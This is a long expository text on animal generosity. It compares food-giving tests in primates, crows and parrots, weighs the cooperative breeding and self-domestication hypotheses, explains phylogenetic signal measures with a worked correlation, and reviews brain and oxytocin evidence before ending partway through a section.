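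The test for birds uses a seesaw instead of a sliding board. When a bird lands on one perch, food rolls within reach of a second perch that is too far away for the first bird to use. The first bird has to stay until another arrives, because the food rolls back as soon as the first bird leaves.

### Fifteen primates

Burkart and colleagues tested 24 groups of 15 species: two lemurs, seven American monkeys, two macaques, and four apes including humans. One group of lion tamarins, close relatives of marmosets, delivered food in 98.6% of trials in the last session, while lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs delivered none in the last two sessions. Japanese macaques made seven deliveries, six of which involved the same juvenile, a daughter of the dominant female.

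The researchers fitted eight statistical models to find out what best predicts a species' score. Each model had one explanatory variable and accounted for how closely related the species are. They compared the models by AICc, a measure of how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity that is larger in small samples. Lower values are better. The best predictor was allomaternal care, the care of young by individuals other than the mother.

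| Explanatory variable | AICc units behind the best model, without humans | With humans |
|---|---|---|
| Allomaternal care | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Strong bonds among females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Strong bonds among males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that often split and merge | 23.8 | 29.4 |

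These gaps are large. If the models are equally complex, their penalties cancel, and a gap of 16 means the observed scores are about *e*⁸, or 3,000, times more probable under the best model than under the runner-up. Pair bonds and social tolerance had weak positive effects of their own, but when the researchers put any two variables into one model, only allomaternal care had a significant effect.

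Brain size was on the list because giving might require an animal to work out what others want, or to restrain itself when it sees food. If so, large-brained species should give more, but they gave less. Although brain size is a crude measure of cognitive architecture, this result suggests that a primate doesn't need an especially powerful brain to give food to others.

The researchers also checked who fed whom, because mates should mostly have fed each other if pair bonds explained giving. Marmoset mates fed each other less often than chance would predict. Lion tamarin mates did favour each other, but they passed 37.5% of the food from these exchanges on to an infant. When the experimenters removed the breeding female for an extra session, the rest of the group still delivered food in 90% of trials. Male chimpanzees, which form strong bonds and hunt together, did not favour other males.

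The children's score fits the pattern for a species in which mothers get so much help. It was 0.85 standard deviations from the line fitted to the other primates, and if the scatter around that line is roughly normal, about 40% of species should be at least that far from it. This conclusion depends on how one rates human child care, though, and Verspeek and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how far humans are cooperative breeders.

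### Why shared child care might matter

The cooperative breeding hypothesis is that species which raise their young cooperatively evolve a stronger tendency to help others. Helpers have to look for chances to feed infants that are not their own, so selection might favour animals that like to give food without being asked. The same disposition would then appear in tests where an animal can use a handle to give food to others. Burkart and colleagues point out that among non-human primates, only marmosets and tamarins regularly offer food unprompted in natural conditions.

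The hypothesis would also explain why humans differ from the other great apes. In *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution*, Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik propose that our ancestors acquired this disposition when they already had an ape's understanding of other minds. Chimpanzees have much of that understanding but lack the disposition, while marmosets have only the disposition. Human generosity to strangers needs further explanation, because most groups of cooperative breeders are families. Burkart and colleagues suggest that a general liking for giving spread to everyone in the group, since unrelated animals that join these families often help as much as relatives do.

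If that is right, human concern for others did not come from our closest relatives, and a resemblance between people and marmosets is convergent evolution. But primates alone can't establish this. Horn and colleagues noted in their 2016 magpie study that, apart from humans, the cooperative breeders in the primate sample all belong to one family, the marmosets and tamarins. These monkeys are also small, and any other trait they share that most primates lack would predict the scores almost as well as cooperative breeding does.

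### Eight members of the crow family

Crows and their relatives offer a better test, because about 40% of the species breed cooperatively and those species are spread across several branches of the family. For *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (2020), Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues gave the seesaw version of the giving test to 72 birds in 11 groups.

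They also wanted to test a rival account, the self-domestication hypothesis, which holds that selection against aggression makes a species more tolerant and, as a by-product, kinder. The same may have happened when people bred tamer animals. Supporters apply the hypothesis to humans and bonobos. Horn and colleagues reasoned that birds that nest in colonies must tolerate close neighbours, so if tolerance leads to giving, colonial species should give more than territorial ones.

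| Species | Cooperative breeder | Nesting | Birds in group | Score | Birds that told the test from both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Colonial | 5 and 4 | 98% and 64% | 4 of 8 |
| Carrion crow | Yes | Territorial | 6 | 57% | 2 of 6 |
| Jackdaw | No | Colonial | 14 | 33% | 2 of 10 |
| Rook | No | Colonial | 12 | 2% | 1 of 3 |
| New Caledonian crow | Assumed not | Territorial | 3 and 2 | 70% and 0% | 1 of 5 |
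| Raven | No | Territorial | 9 | 21% | 1 of 7 |
| Large-billed crow | No | Territorial | 9 | 16% | 1 of 9 |
| Siberian jay | No | Territorial | 5 and 3 | 0% and 0% | 0 of 7 |

The last column leaves out birds that never completed the training. A bird counted toward its group's score only if it landed significantly more often in the test than in both the empty and the blocked controls.

The table gives some support to both hypotheses. The magpies, which breed cooperatively and nest in colonies, gave the most. Carrion crows share only the cooperative breeding and jackdaws only the colonial nesting, and both gave more than ravens, large-billed crows and jays. Some of the low scores may have other causes. Only three of the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus, so a willing rook had few neighbours to feed. The jays were the only birds tested in the wild, and they survive the winter on food they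 hide for themselves.

For their main analysis, the researchers counted landings on the perch rather than deliveries, because a delivery also requires a neighbour to turn up in time. Females from cooperatively breeding species landed about 10 more times over the last two sessions than other females, while colonial nesting made little difference. Males from colonial species landed about 15 more times than other males, and cooperative breeding made little difference.

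The result for males is fairly robust, because it held when the researchers left out any one of the eight species. The result for females held in only two of those eight cases. The female result is also unexpected, since males do more of the helping in many of these species. Horn and colleagues suggest that females depend heavily on helpers while incubating, and so may feed others all year to keep them in the group. They suggest that males in colonial species may give to show strength and so avoid damaging fights. Neither motive would be much like human kindness, even if the birds fed each other as often as people do.

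A more basic problem is that the analysis treats 51 birds as separate pieces of evidence, even though breeding and nesting are traits of species. It therefore has at most eight cases, and only two of them breed cooperatively. When the researchers fitted a model that included species and their relationships, the estimated effect of cooperative breeding was 10 landings, with an interval from 0.08 to 19.9, which barely excludes zero.

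### Four parrots

Parrots rarely breed cooperatively, but eclectus parrots do, with several males bringing food to each nesting female. In *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025) used the same seesaw to compare them with three other species. They repeated the test two to ten weeks later in every species except the macaws.

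| Species | Cooperative breeder | Nesting | Birds tested | Trials with food delivered | When repeated | Deliveries with nobody already waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | Territorial | 5 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Blue-headed macaw | No | Territorial | 7 | 94.3% | Not repeated | 9.1% |
| Galah | No | Colonial | 12 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 86.2% |
| African grey parrot | No | Territorial | 8 | 25% | 82.5% | 10% |

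The eclectus parrots, the cooperative breeders, came first, as the hypothesis predicts, but only narrowly. With five trials per bird in each session, they delivered food in 49 of 50 trials, and the macaws did so in 66 of 70. The parrots' percentages aren't strictly comparable with the crows' scores because they include food delivered by every bird, whether or not it responded to the controls. None of the African greys landed more often in the test than in both controls, so their 25% would be zero under the rule used for crows.

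Two of the five eclectus parrots and two of the galahs had also found a way to get their own food sooner. In the control sessions, landing on the perch ended a regular trial, and every sixth trial was a motivation trial, in which a bird could feed itself. These four birds kept landing on the perch until a motivation trial came. Over all five test sessions, the eclectus parrots delivered food in 99.2% of trials, but without those two birds the figure was 48.8%. The lower figure may understate the other birds' willingness to give, since one of them might have landed if those two hadn't got there first. But those two may have fed others as a way to get food sooner themselves.

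The primate version of the test created the same incentive, because a delivery ended the trial early and so brought the next motivation trial closer. An animal that had worked this out would give in the test and stop in the blocked control, where a pull delivers nothing and saves no time, just as an ideal altruist would. Marmosets may not be able to work this out, because the reward can be several trials away, but the standard controls wouldn't rule it out.

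The last column looks more favourable to the cooperative breeding hypothesis, but the difference between species may have as much to do with the aviary as with the birds. Brucks and colleagues counted a delivery as proactive if the recipient's perch was empty when the giver landed, and as reactive if another bird was already there. Every eclectus delivery was proactive and most of the macaws' were reactive, but the galahs, which don't breed cooperatively, were also mostly proactive. The eclectus parrots and galahs shared an aviary in the Netherlands, where a metal bar beneath the seesaw let them sit beside the perch and step on and off it. The macaws and greys lived in a park in Tenerife, where there was no such bar.

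The parrots also did not support the link between colonial nesting and giving. Males from territorial species landed about three times as often as male galahs, the opposite of the result in crows. Brucks and colleagues found that more tolerant species landed more often, but their model uses three traits to explain four species. Three traits plus a baseline can fit any four averages, whatever the real causes. They acknowledge that they could not test the three traits independently.

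### Tolerance or mutual need

Self-domestication has some support, particularly from the male crows, but less overall than cooperative breeding. In primates, tolerance predicted giving much less well than cooperative breeding did, and nesting was related to giving in opposite ways in crows and parrots. Bonobos should be the best case for the hypothesis, yet those that Verspeek and colleagues tested hardly ever fed each other. A defender could reply that bonobos may not be especially tolerant. *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?* describes mixed and sometimes contradictory findings on whether they are more tolerant than chimpanzees. That reply would preserve the link between tolerance and giving, but the hypothesis would lose its main animal example.

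Tolerance is also hard to measure. The evenness index was unrelated to giving among the crows, probably because even a dominant crow takes a piece of food, flies off to hide it, and leaves the next piece to another bird. *Cofeeding tolerance in chimpanzees depends on group composition*, by DeTroy, Ross and colleagues, presents eight years of data from four chimpanzee groups that call into question the usual practice of treating tolerance as a fixed trait of a species.

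Under the broader interdependence hypothesis, animals help those they depend on, and cooperative breeding is one of several ways they come to depend on each other. One can write this as Hamilton's rule with *s* in place of relatedness, *sb* > *c*, where *s* is the helper's stake in the recipient, or how much of the recipient's benefit comes back to the helper. A bird that can't raise chicks without helpers has a stake in all of them. A monkey that needs one ally in fights has a large stake in that ally and very little in anyone else.

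The macaws give a great deal without breeding cooperatively or sharing food very evenly. Brucks and colleagues suggest that they give because they live in small groups and depend on each other, while African greys live in large flocks with changing membership. The researchers proposed this after seeing the results, though, and little is known about wild macaws of this species. The evidence from individual pairs is better. In all four parrot species, birds gave more food to partners they often preened or fed in daily life.

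The most recent extension of the test, *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, examined this idea in macaques. Macaque societies vary by species, from strict hierarchies, in which an animal's relatives and allies matter a great deal, to more relaxed groups. The researchers gave the group service test to 96 animals in nine groups and found that macaques were more likely to feed relatives and animals that tolerated them at food. They counted how many individuals gave, rather than how much food a group delivered, so their results can't be placed on the same scale as the earlier scores.

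In a separate test, two macaques had to pull the two ends of a string at the same time to get food for both. In the strictest societies, 32% of possible pairs succeeded at least once, compared with 89% in the most relaxed. Yet the strict societies had more successes overall, because a few pairs worked together repeatedly. A computer simulation of grooming also produced fewer but more stable friendships when the hierarchy was steep. These results fit the idea that macaques in strict societies depend heavily on a few partners.

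The hypothesis may explain too much. Macaques favoured relatives, while the parrots gave more food to non-relatives, and one can find a reason why each depended on the animals it fed. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to measure which animals depend on which before running the giving test. The distinction between the two kinds of dependence is still useful for comparing values, because a magpie that feeds any bird that turns up and a macaque that feeds only its allies may get the same score. People give in both ways, so either animal could resemble us in one way but not the other.

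### What so few groups can establish

Eleven of the 15 primate species had one group each, as did five of the eight crow species and all four parrot species. The three crow species with two groups give some idea of how far one group's score can be from its species average. The two groups' scores differed by 34 points in magpies, 70 in New Caledonian crows and none in jays. Pooling these gives a typical deviation of about 32 points between a group and its species average. Three pairs are a poor basis for an estimate, and one New Caledonian group had only two birds. But an error anywhere near that size would make the differences between jackdaws, ravens and large-billed crows meaningless. It would be less likely to explain the difference between magpies and jays.

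Most of the giving also came from a few individuals. Only 12 of the 55 trained crows and their relatives, and six of the 32 parrots, distinguished the test from both controls. In the New Caledonian crow group that scored 70%, one juvenile provided almost all the food, so a high group score can come from one unusual bird. Nobody has seen young birds of that species feed others in the wild. The other birds in the group may have been unwilling to give, or just slower to reach the perch.

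The argument that cooperative breeding is linked to giving depends on how many times such breeding evolved, because species that inherited it from the same ancestor don't count as separate evidence. Among the species tested, it probably evolved separately five times: in marmosets and tamarins, humans, magpies, carrion crows and eclectus parrots. All five groups gave a lot. If cooperative breeding had nothing to do with giving, the two cooperative species in the crow family would take the top two places among eight by chance one time in 28, and the eclectus parrot would come first among four one time in four. Both would happen about one time in 112.

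That calculation favors the hypothesis by averaging the two New Caledonian crow groups. If only the better group had been included, carrion crows would have come third. The eclectus parrots led by only a few trials. Among the primates, all seven marmoset and tamarin groups lived at the Zurich institute that led the study, while many of the other species lived in zoos. Burkart and colleagues used the same procedure everywhere, but the animals still differed in how they lived and how used they were to experiments. Two of the marmoset groups had already taken part in tests of giving.

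Cooperative breeders have also failed other tests. Verspeek and colleagues list negative results for cotton-top tamarins and meerkats, and positive results for several species that don't breed cooperatively. Shared care of the young may make animals more willing to offer food to their group without making them more helpful in general.

Testing more groups per species would help settle this. Burkart and colleagues still found the link with allomaternal care when they analyzed the 24 groups as separate cases, but five of those groups were marmosets and only one was chimpanzees. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that chimpanzee groups differ in how much they give. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021), a published dataset, addresses whether the 2014 result would hold with several groups of every species, but its summary doesn't include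 the answer. The broad contrast between marmosets and macaques would probably hold, since it is much larger than the typical error estimated from the crows. The huge AICc gaps might not, because the analysis treats a species' score as equally reliable whether it comes from five groups or one.

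## Measuring whether similarity falls with evolutionary distance

Scores on the giving test don't fall steadily with evolutionary distance from humans, since bonobos hardly fed each other and one group of magpies nearly always did. But testing only one or two groups per species produces errors large enough to hide a real trend. To look for such a trend, biologists use standard measures of phylogenetic signal, the degree to which closely related species resemble each other in a trait more than distant ones do.

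The distance hypothesis is narrower because it concerns resemblance to humans. Suppose all monkeys and apes gave almost nothing, all birds gave a lot, and humans had recently become generous. Giving would have a strong phylogenetic signal, yet we would be more like birds than like monkeys and apes. A strong signal would make the distance hypothesis more plausible, but testing it also requires comparing other species directly with humans.

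### Drift along a family tree

The usual starting point is a model called Brownian motion. In each generation the trait goes up or down by a small random amount, and the next generation starts from the new value. When a species splits in two, both branches start with the same value and then drift independently. Species that split recently have had little time to drift apart.

If the trait gains a variance of *σ*² per million years, two species that split *d* million years ago will typically differ by

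√(2*σ*²*d*)

The factor of 2 is there because both branches have been drifting. If giving drifts at a rate that typically makes humans and bonobos differ by 10 percentage points after 6 million years, humans should differ from macaques by about 21 points, from marmosets by 26 and from magpies by 73. This is a simple numerical version of the distance hypothesis. It can't be exactly right for a percentage, because a score that drifts to 0 or 100 has to stop or turn back. Over 319 million years, that could erase much of the trend.

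Relatives resemble each other under this model even though nothing constrains the trait, so a strong signal is not evidence that a trait is hard to change. The signal is also no weaker for a trait that drifts quickly, because a higher *σ*² increases all the differences in the same proportion.

### K and lambda

Blomberg, Garland and Ives (2003), in *Testing for Phylogenetic Signal in Comparative Data*, introduced a measure called *K*:

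*K* = (observed MSE₀/MSE) ÷ (MSE₀/MSE expected under Brownian motion)

MSE₀ is the spread of the species' values around their estimated ancestral value, ignoring who is related to whom. MSE is the spread after adjusting for shared ancestry. The more closely the resemblances follow the family tree, the smaller MSE is and the larger the ratio MSE₀/MSE. Dividing this ratio by the one expected under Brownian motion allows comparison between trees of different sizes and shapes. If *K* is 1, relatives are as similar as Brownian motion predicts. A *K* near 0 means they are hardly more alike than species picked at random, and a *K* above 1 means they are more alike than Brownian motion predicts.

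The other common measure is Pagel's *λ* (lambda). Under Brownian motion, the expected similarity between two species is proportional to how long they shared a lineage before splitting. Researchers multiply these shared times by *λ* and choose the *λ* that best fits the data. A *λ* of 1 leaves the shared times unchanged, so the trait fits Brownian motion on that tree. A *λ* of 0 removes them, so the trait values of a species' relatives don't help predict its own. For example, *Identifying environmental versus phylogenetic correlates of behavioural ecology in gibbons* reports values close to 1 for the group size and home range of gibbons.

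To check whether a signal could be due to chance, researchers can shuffle the species' values around the tree many times. The signal is significant if relatives are more alike in the real arrangement than in at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Blomberg and colleagues tried this on traits simulated to drift along a tree, and needed about 20 species to detect the signal four times out of five. With four species, no result can be significant because there are too few distinct shuffles.

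### Behaviour compared with bodies

Blomberg and colleagues then calculated *K* for 121 published traits on 35 family trees of plants, fruit flies, fish, lizards, birds and mammals. They averaged the logarithm of *K* for each type of trait, and the table shows those averages converted back to *K*. The table omits the four ecological traits, which were too few to analyse.

| Type of trait | Number of traits | Average *K* (95% interval) |
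|---|---|---|
| Body size | 24 | 0.83 (0.63 to 1.07) |
| Form, such as limb length | 35 | 0.71 (0.59 to 0.85) |
| Life history, such as age at maturity | 20 | 0.63 (0.45 to 0.89) |
| Physiology, such as metabolic rate | 21 | 0.54 (0.41 to 0.72) |
| Behaviour | 17 | 0.35 (0.23 to 0.54) |

Behaviour had a significantly weaker signal than every other type of trait. But 49 of the 53 traits measured in more than 20 species had a significant signal, and these included behavioural traits.

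This is only a rough guide to values. The behavioural traits included how far animals travel in a day, the size of their prey and the temperature they prefer, which have little to do with helping or fairness. Only seven studies measured both behaviour and other traits in the same species, and in those the difference was not significant.

Jason Kamilar and Natalie Cooper (2013) similarly surveyed 31 traits in primates. Brain size and body mass had the strongest signals, territoriality had a moderate one, and most of the other traits had weak ones. But some social traits follow descent closely. *Evolutionary transitions toward pair living in nonhuman primates* classified 362 species by whether they live alone, in pairs or in groups, and found a *K* of 0.93.

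### Macaques that take after their relatives

Macaque social style, which ranges from strict to relaxed, is another exception. Thierry, Iwaniuk and Pellis compared 16 species in *The influence of phylogeny on the social behaviour of macaques* and found that their overall pattern of social organisation strongly followed the evolutionary tree, as did seven of the 22 individual traits they examined.

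Later researchers measured the dominance hierarchies more precisely. In *Hierarchical steepness and phylogenetic models*, Balasubramaniam, Dittmar and colleagues (2012) found evidence that closely related species have similarly steep hierarchies. *Measuring dominance certainty and assessing its impact on individual and societal health* reports a comparison of 34 groups from ten species, in which closely related species were also more alike in how clear-cut their ranks were.

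The reason relatives are alike is less clear. *Hierarchical Steepness, Counter-Aggression, and Macaque Social Style Scale* (Schino, 2012) suggests that the traits that make up a social style may have become linked when ancestral macaques adapted to similar conditions. Alternatively, macaques may have inherited each trait separately, with no link between the traits beyond shared ancestry.

The resemblance may not extend to tolerance at food, which is closer to what the giving tests measure. *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies* compared groups of several macaque species by scattering peanuts and counting how many animals fed together. The supposedly strict species tended to be more tolerant than the relaxed ones, contrary to their classification. That classification is based on adult females, whereas the peanut test included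 males and juveniles. Among adult females alone, the stricter species did have steeper hierarchies. So closely related macaques may have similar female hierarchies without being similar in how readily a group shares food.

### The signal for giving in crows

Horn and colleagues measured this more directly in the crow family. They estimated an average *λ* of 0.035 for how often birds landed on the perch that feeds others, with an interval from 0 to 0.185. On its face, this means that descent explains almost nothing about which birds feed others.

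However, their model also included sex, cooperative breeding and colonial nesting, so *λ* measures only the resemblance that these factors don't explain. If two related species both give because they inherited cooperative breeding from a common ancestor, the model can attribute the similarity to breeding instead of descent. They also fitted the model to the landings of individual birds, which varied a great deal within species, and this variation probably lowered *λ* further. Otherwise, such a narrow interval from eight species would be surprising, since it takes about 20 to detect a signal reliably.

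All crows are equally distant from humans, so even a perfect measurement within the crow family could not directly test the distance hypothesis. It could only show whether giving is a trait that closer relatives tend to share.

### A correlation by hand

A rank correlation, which measures whether two lists put the same items in a similar order, can test whether similarity falls with evolutionary distance from humans. The example below uses the seven species whose scores Brucks and colleagues quote for comparison with their parrots, so the species were not chosen to suit the result.

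Burkart and colleagues plotted the human score on a graph without stating the number. ECN (2014) reports that humans almost always gave, so the table uses 95% as a stand-in. Any human score above 80% would produce the same ranks. Tied species each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise take.

| Species | Split from humans (million years ago) | Score | Difference from humans | Rank by split | Rank by difference |
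|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonobo | 6 | 2% | 93 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Japanese macaque | 26 | 7.7% | 87.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Capuchin | 42 | 3.1% | 91.9 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Marmoset | 42 | 60.9% | 34.1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Azure-winged magpie | 319 | 98% | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Raven | 319 | 21% | 74 | 6 | 3 |
| Rook | 319 | 2% | 93 | 6 | 6.5 |

If the distance hypothesis is right, species with a high rank in one of the last two columns should have a high rank in the other. Both columns average 4, so the next step is to subtract 4 from every rank. For the bonobo this gives −3 and 2.5, which multiply to −7.5. The products for all seven species, from top to bottom, are

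−7.5 + 0 − 0.5 + 1 − 6 − 2 + 5 = −10

The squared deviations add up to 25.5 for the splits and 27.5 for the differences. The correlation is therefore

*ρ* = −10 / √(25.5 × 27.5) ≈ −0.38

A perfect match with the distance hypothesis would give a correlation close to 1. The negative correlation means that, in this sample, species more closely related to us tended to differ from us more. But it is far from significant. With seven species, *ρ* would have to be above about 0.79 or below about −0.79.

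The scores are not strictly comparable either. The scores for marmosets, capuchins and macaques cover all the test sessions. Those for crows cover only the last two and leave out birds that failed the controls. The magpies' 98% comes from the better of two groups, although using the average of 81% would not change the ranks.

Replacing one score can change the correlation a lot. In *Prosociality in a despotic society*, a different group of Japanese macaques delivered food in 72.8% of trials, or 68.8% when the researchers counted only animals that seemed to give on purpose. Using 68.8% instead of 7.7% moves the correlation to −0.17. Adding the four parrots to the original seven species moves it the other way, to −0.56. None of these versions supports the distance hypothesis, but they differ enough that the exact figure means little.

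The seven species also provide less evidence than seven independent cases would. Magpies, ravens and rooks shared most of their history since the ancestors of birds split from ours, so whatever happened along that branch affected all three. The table has only four different distances. With one species at each distance, even a perfect trend in the predicted direction would happen by chance one time in 24.

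### Why a signal can be weak

A weak signal could have several explanations, with different implications for the distance hypothesis. One is that selection keeps adapting each species to its current way of life, which can erase the resemblance between relatives. Convergence goes further and makes distant species alike. In either case the distance hypothesis would fail, and a species' way of life would predict its behaviour better than its ancestry would.

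Measurement error can produce the same weak signal when relatives really are alike. Suppose a trait follows Brownian motion perfectly, so its true *λ* is 1. If real differences between species have a variance of *V* and errors add a variance of *E*, researchers will on average find

*λ* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

With as much error as real variation, *λ* falls to one half.

The errors in the crow scores may be even larger than that. Crow groups typically deviate from their species average by 32 points, which implies an average error variance of about 830, after allowing for the smaller error when a species has two groups. The variance between the eight species' scores is about 760. On these figures, errors alone could produce all the differences between species, and the scores would contain almost no signal even if giving closely followed descent. The estimate is rough, but the error is too large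 to ignore.

Such errors can arise because a species' score depends partly on which animals live in the group that researchers test. For example, Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, found that marmoset groups with more adult female helpers gave less.

Random error can't easily explain everything, though, because it would not tend to put cooperative breeders near the top among primates, crows and parrots alike, as happened in the giving test. Most likely, giving has adapted to how species raise their young, and the scores are too noisy to show whether descent matters as well. Testing more species would help, and so would testing more groups of each, because adding species with only one poorly measured group each would leave *λ* too low.

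### Do abilities follow a different pattern?

An animal's abilities might follow descent more closely than its values do. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both tests. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the food being moved somewhere else. It failed if it searched the old place. In the other, the animal learned to get food from an opaque cylinder by reaching round the side, then faced a transparent one. It failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

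Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, while group size was a poor one. In the primate giving test, by contrast, species with larger brains gave slightly less, if anything. Brain size had one of the strongest phylogenetic signals in Kamilar and Cooper's survey, so an ability that depends on it should tend to be similar in related species, but giving has no such link to a trait that changes slowly.

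But an ability can be similar in birds and apes after 319 million years of separate evolution. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three members of the crow family perform as well as great apes despite having much smaller brains. Yet groups of these three species scored from 0% to 70% in the giving test, and bonobos, which are great apes, scored 2%. Being able to hold back from food may help an animal give it away, but these species all have that ability and still differ widely in how much they give.

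It is unclear how much these tests reveal about self-control. The raven study distinguishes between stopping a movement, which the cylinder task requires, and the more demanding ability to turn down a small reward now for a larger one later. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that MacLean's conclusions don't explain how self-control evolved. MacLean's team also linked success to a varied diet, but *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* cites a study in which the pheasants that did worse on similar tasks ate a wider range of foods.

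Researchers have also measured self-control better than giving. MacLean's team tested an average of about 16 animals per species and scored each one, while most species in the giving test have a single score for one group. Self-control could seem to follow descent more closely just because its scores contain less error. To find out whether abilities follow descent more closely than values do, researchers would have to give both kinds of test to the same animals, in at least 20 species with several groups of each.

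## Brain evidence: shared social chemistry in differently built brains

Members of the crow family can restrain themselves from taking food as well as great apes can, although their brains are built very differently. Some of them also feed their group mates far more readily than apes do. Descent is a poor predictor of which species give to others, so perhaps brain structure is a better one.

### Bird brains and neuron counts

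Mammals do much of their perceiving and planning with the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, where neurons lie in six layers. Birds have no such sheet. In the corresponding part of their brain, the pallium, most neurons lie in clusters. A century ago, anatomists concluded from this that birds act mainly on reflex, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025).

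Birds make up for their small brains by packing neurons tightly. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds (which include crows) and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. The table combines Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues' 2016 neuron counts for birds with earlier counts for monkeys, and adds the giving scores.

| Species | Neurons in the cortex or pallium | Score on the giving test |
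|---|---|---|
| Marmoset | about 245 million | 60.9% |
| Jackdaw | about 490 million | 33% |
| Rook | about 820 million | 2% |
| Capuchin | about 1.1 billion | 3.1% |
| Raven | about 1.2 billion | 21% |

Generosity scores tend to fall from top to bottom as neuron counts rise, with a rank correlation of −0.6, but five species are too few to establish a trend in either direction. Humans don't fit a falling trend, since they have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex and give a lot.

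Neuron counts are a doubtful guide even to intelligence. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues point out that the counts rise with body size in birds and mammals, and that some small-brained fish have abilities comparable to those of primates.

### Similar circuits built in different ways

How neurons are connected is more informative than how many there are. In both mammals and birds, sensory information passes through three kinds of neuron in the pallium. The first kind receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. The second combines them with other information, and the third sends the result to the rest of the brain. In 1969 the anatomist Harvey Karten concluded from this resemblance that both groups had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the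 two circuits grow from different regions, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tracked how sensory circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. They gave chick embryos a label that only dividing cells take up, which showed when each neuron formed and where it settled. In the main chick circuit, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus are among the first to form, whereas mice make other cortical neurons first. The last neurons to form in a mouse join the circuit and combine information, while the last to form in that part of the chick brain stay outside the circuit. The chick circuit also grows from a region that in mammals mostly produces part of the amygdala and the cortex for smell.

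The researchers then compared which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were similar in chicks and mice. Among excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, only one of the chick types they examined resembled any mouse type. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same pattern across chickens, mice and reptiles, except that excitatory neurons around the hippocampus had also changed little.

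This is good evidence that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately. But it assumes, as Rueda-Alaña and colleagues state, that an inherited circuit would still develop in the inherited way. Some biologists would count two cells as inherited from the same ancestor if they use the same genes, wherever they first formed. Geckos complicate the matter further, because one of their circuits forms in the mammalian order and another in the avian order. When Quanta Magazine asked specialists whether Puelles or Karten was right, one said Puelles, another leaned towards Karten, and a third said both.

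Crows and primates also show similar patterns of neural activity when they hold something in memory, according to the *NSF Workshop Report*, a review of intelligence across animals.

None of these studies measured kindness, and the giving test suggests the layout of the pallium has little to do with kindness. Azure-winged magpies gave far more than ravens, which have the same kind of pallium, and marmosets also give a lot, though their pallium is very different from a magpie's.

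### The social decision-making network

Brain regions below the cortex have changed much less. Researchers had identified a set of connected regions in mammals that help control aggression, sex, parental care and the recognition of other animals. Lauren O'Connell and Hans Hofmann proposed combining this set with the brain's reward system into a "social decision-making network" that all vertebrates share. The reward system makes some outcomes attractive, so the combined network would help an animal decide whether to approach, feed or fight another animal.

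A 2012 study compared the activity of ten genes involved in brain chemistry across 12 brain regions, using published data on 88 species of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. The patterns had changed very little over 450 million years. The locations of receptors, the proteins that detect chemical signals, had changed less than the places where the brain makes the chemicals.

One of those chemicals is oxytocin, which acts both as a hormone and as a signal between neurons. According to *Oxytocin Receptors Regulate Social Preference in Zebrafish*, every vertebrate studied has some version of it. Birds have mesotocin, and most fish have isotocin.

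The evidence for the network is somewhat circular, because biologists rely partly on brain chemistry to decide which region of a fish's brain corresponds to which region of a mouse's. The network also serves conflict as much as care. *Neuroendocrine Mechanisms Underlying Non-breeding Aggression* describes its role in territorial fights among song sparrows and electric fish. Humans also use regions beyond these old ones to make social decisions. Medina, Abellán and Desfilis (2019), in *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality*, describe a second network in primates, which includes parts of the neocortex and handles social perception and decisions.

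A network that every vertebrate has cannot by itself explain why some vertebrates are generous, but small differences within it might. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and meadow voles don't, although the two species are closely related and have very similar brains. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to give male meadow voles extra receptors for vasopressin, a close chemical relative of oxytocin, in one part of the reward system. The treated males then preferred to huddle with their partner rather than a stranger, as prairie voles do. The treatment changed the voles' social preferences without redesigning how they learn.

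### Oxytocin in fish, mice and jays

Removing the chemistry is a more direct test of whether it does the same job in different animals. In 2023 Ibukun Akinrinade and colleagues let zebrafish watch a group in another tank react to a substance that signals danger. Ordinary fish froze when they saw the others' alarm. Fish with a mutation that left them without oxytocin, or without its receptor, did not, as *The Role of Oxytocin in Early-Life-Stress-Related Neuropsychiatric Disorders* also recounts. Injected oxytocin restored the response in the fish that could not make it, but not in those without the receptor. The mutation could also have disrupted brain development, but an injection would not quickly repair a badly formed brain, so the recovery suggests that the fish had failed to freeze because they lacked oxytocin.

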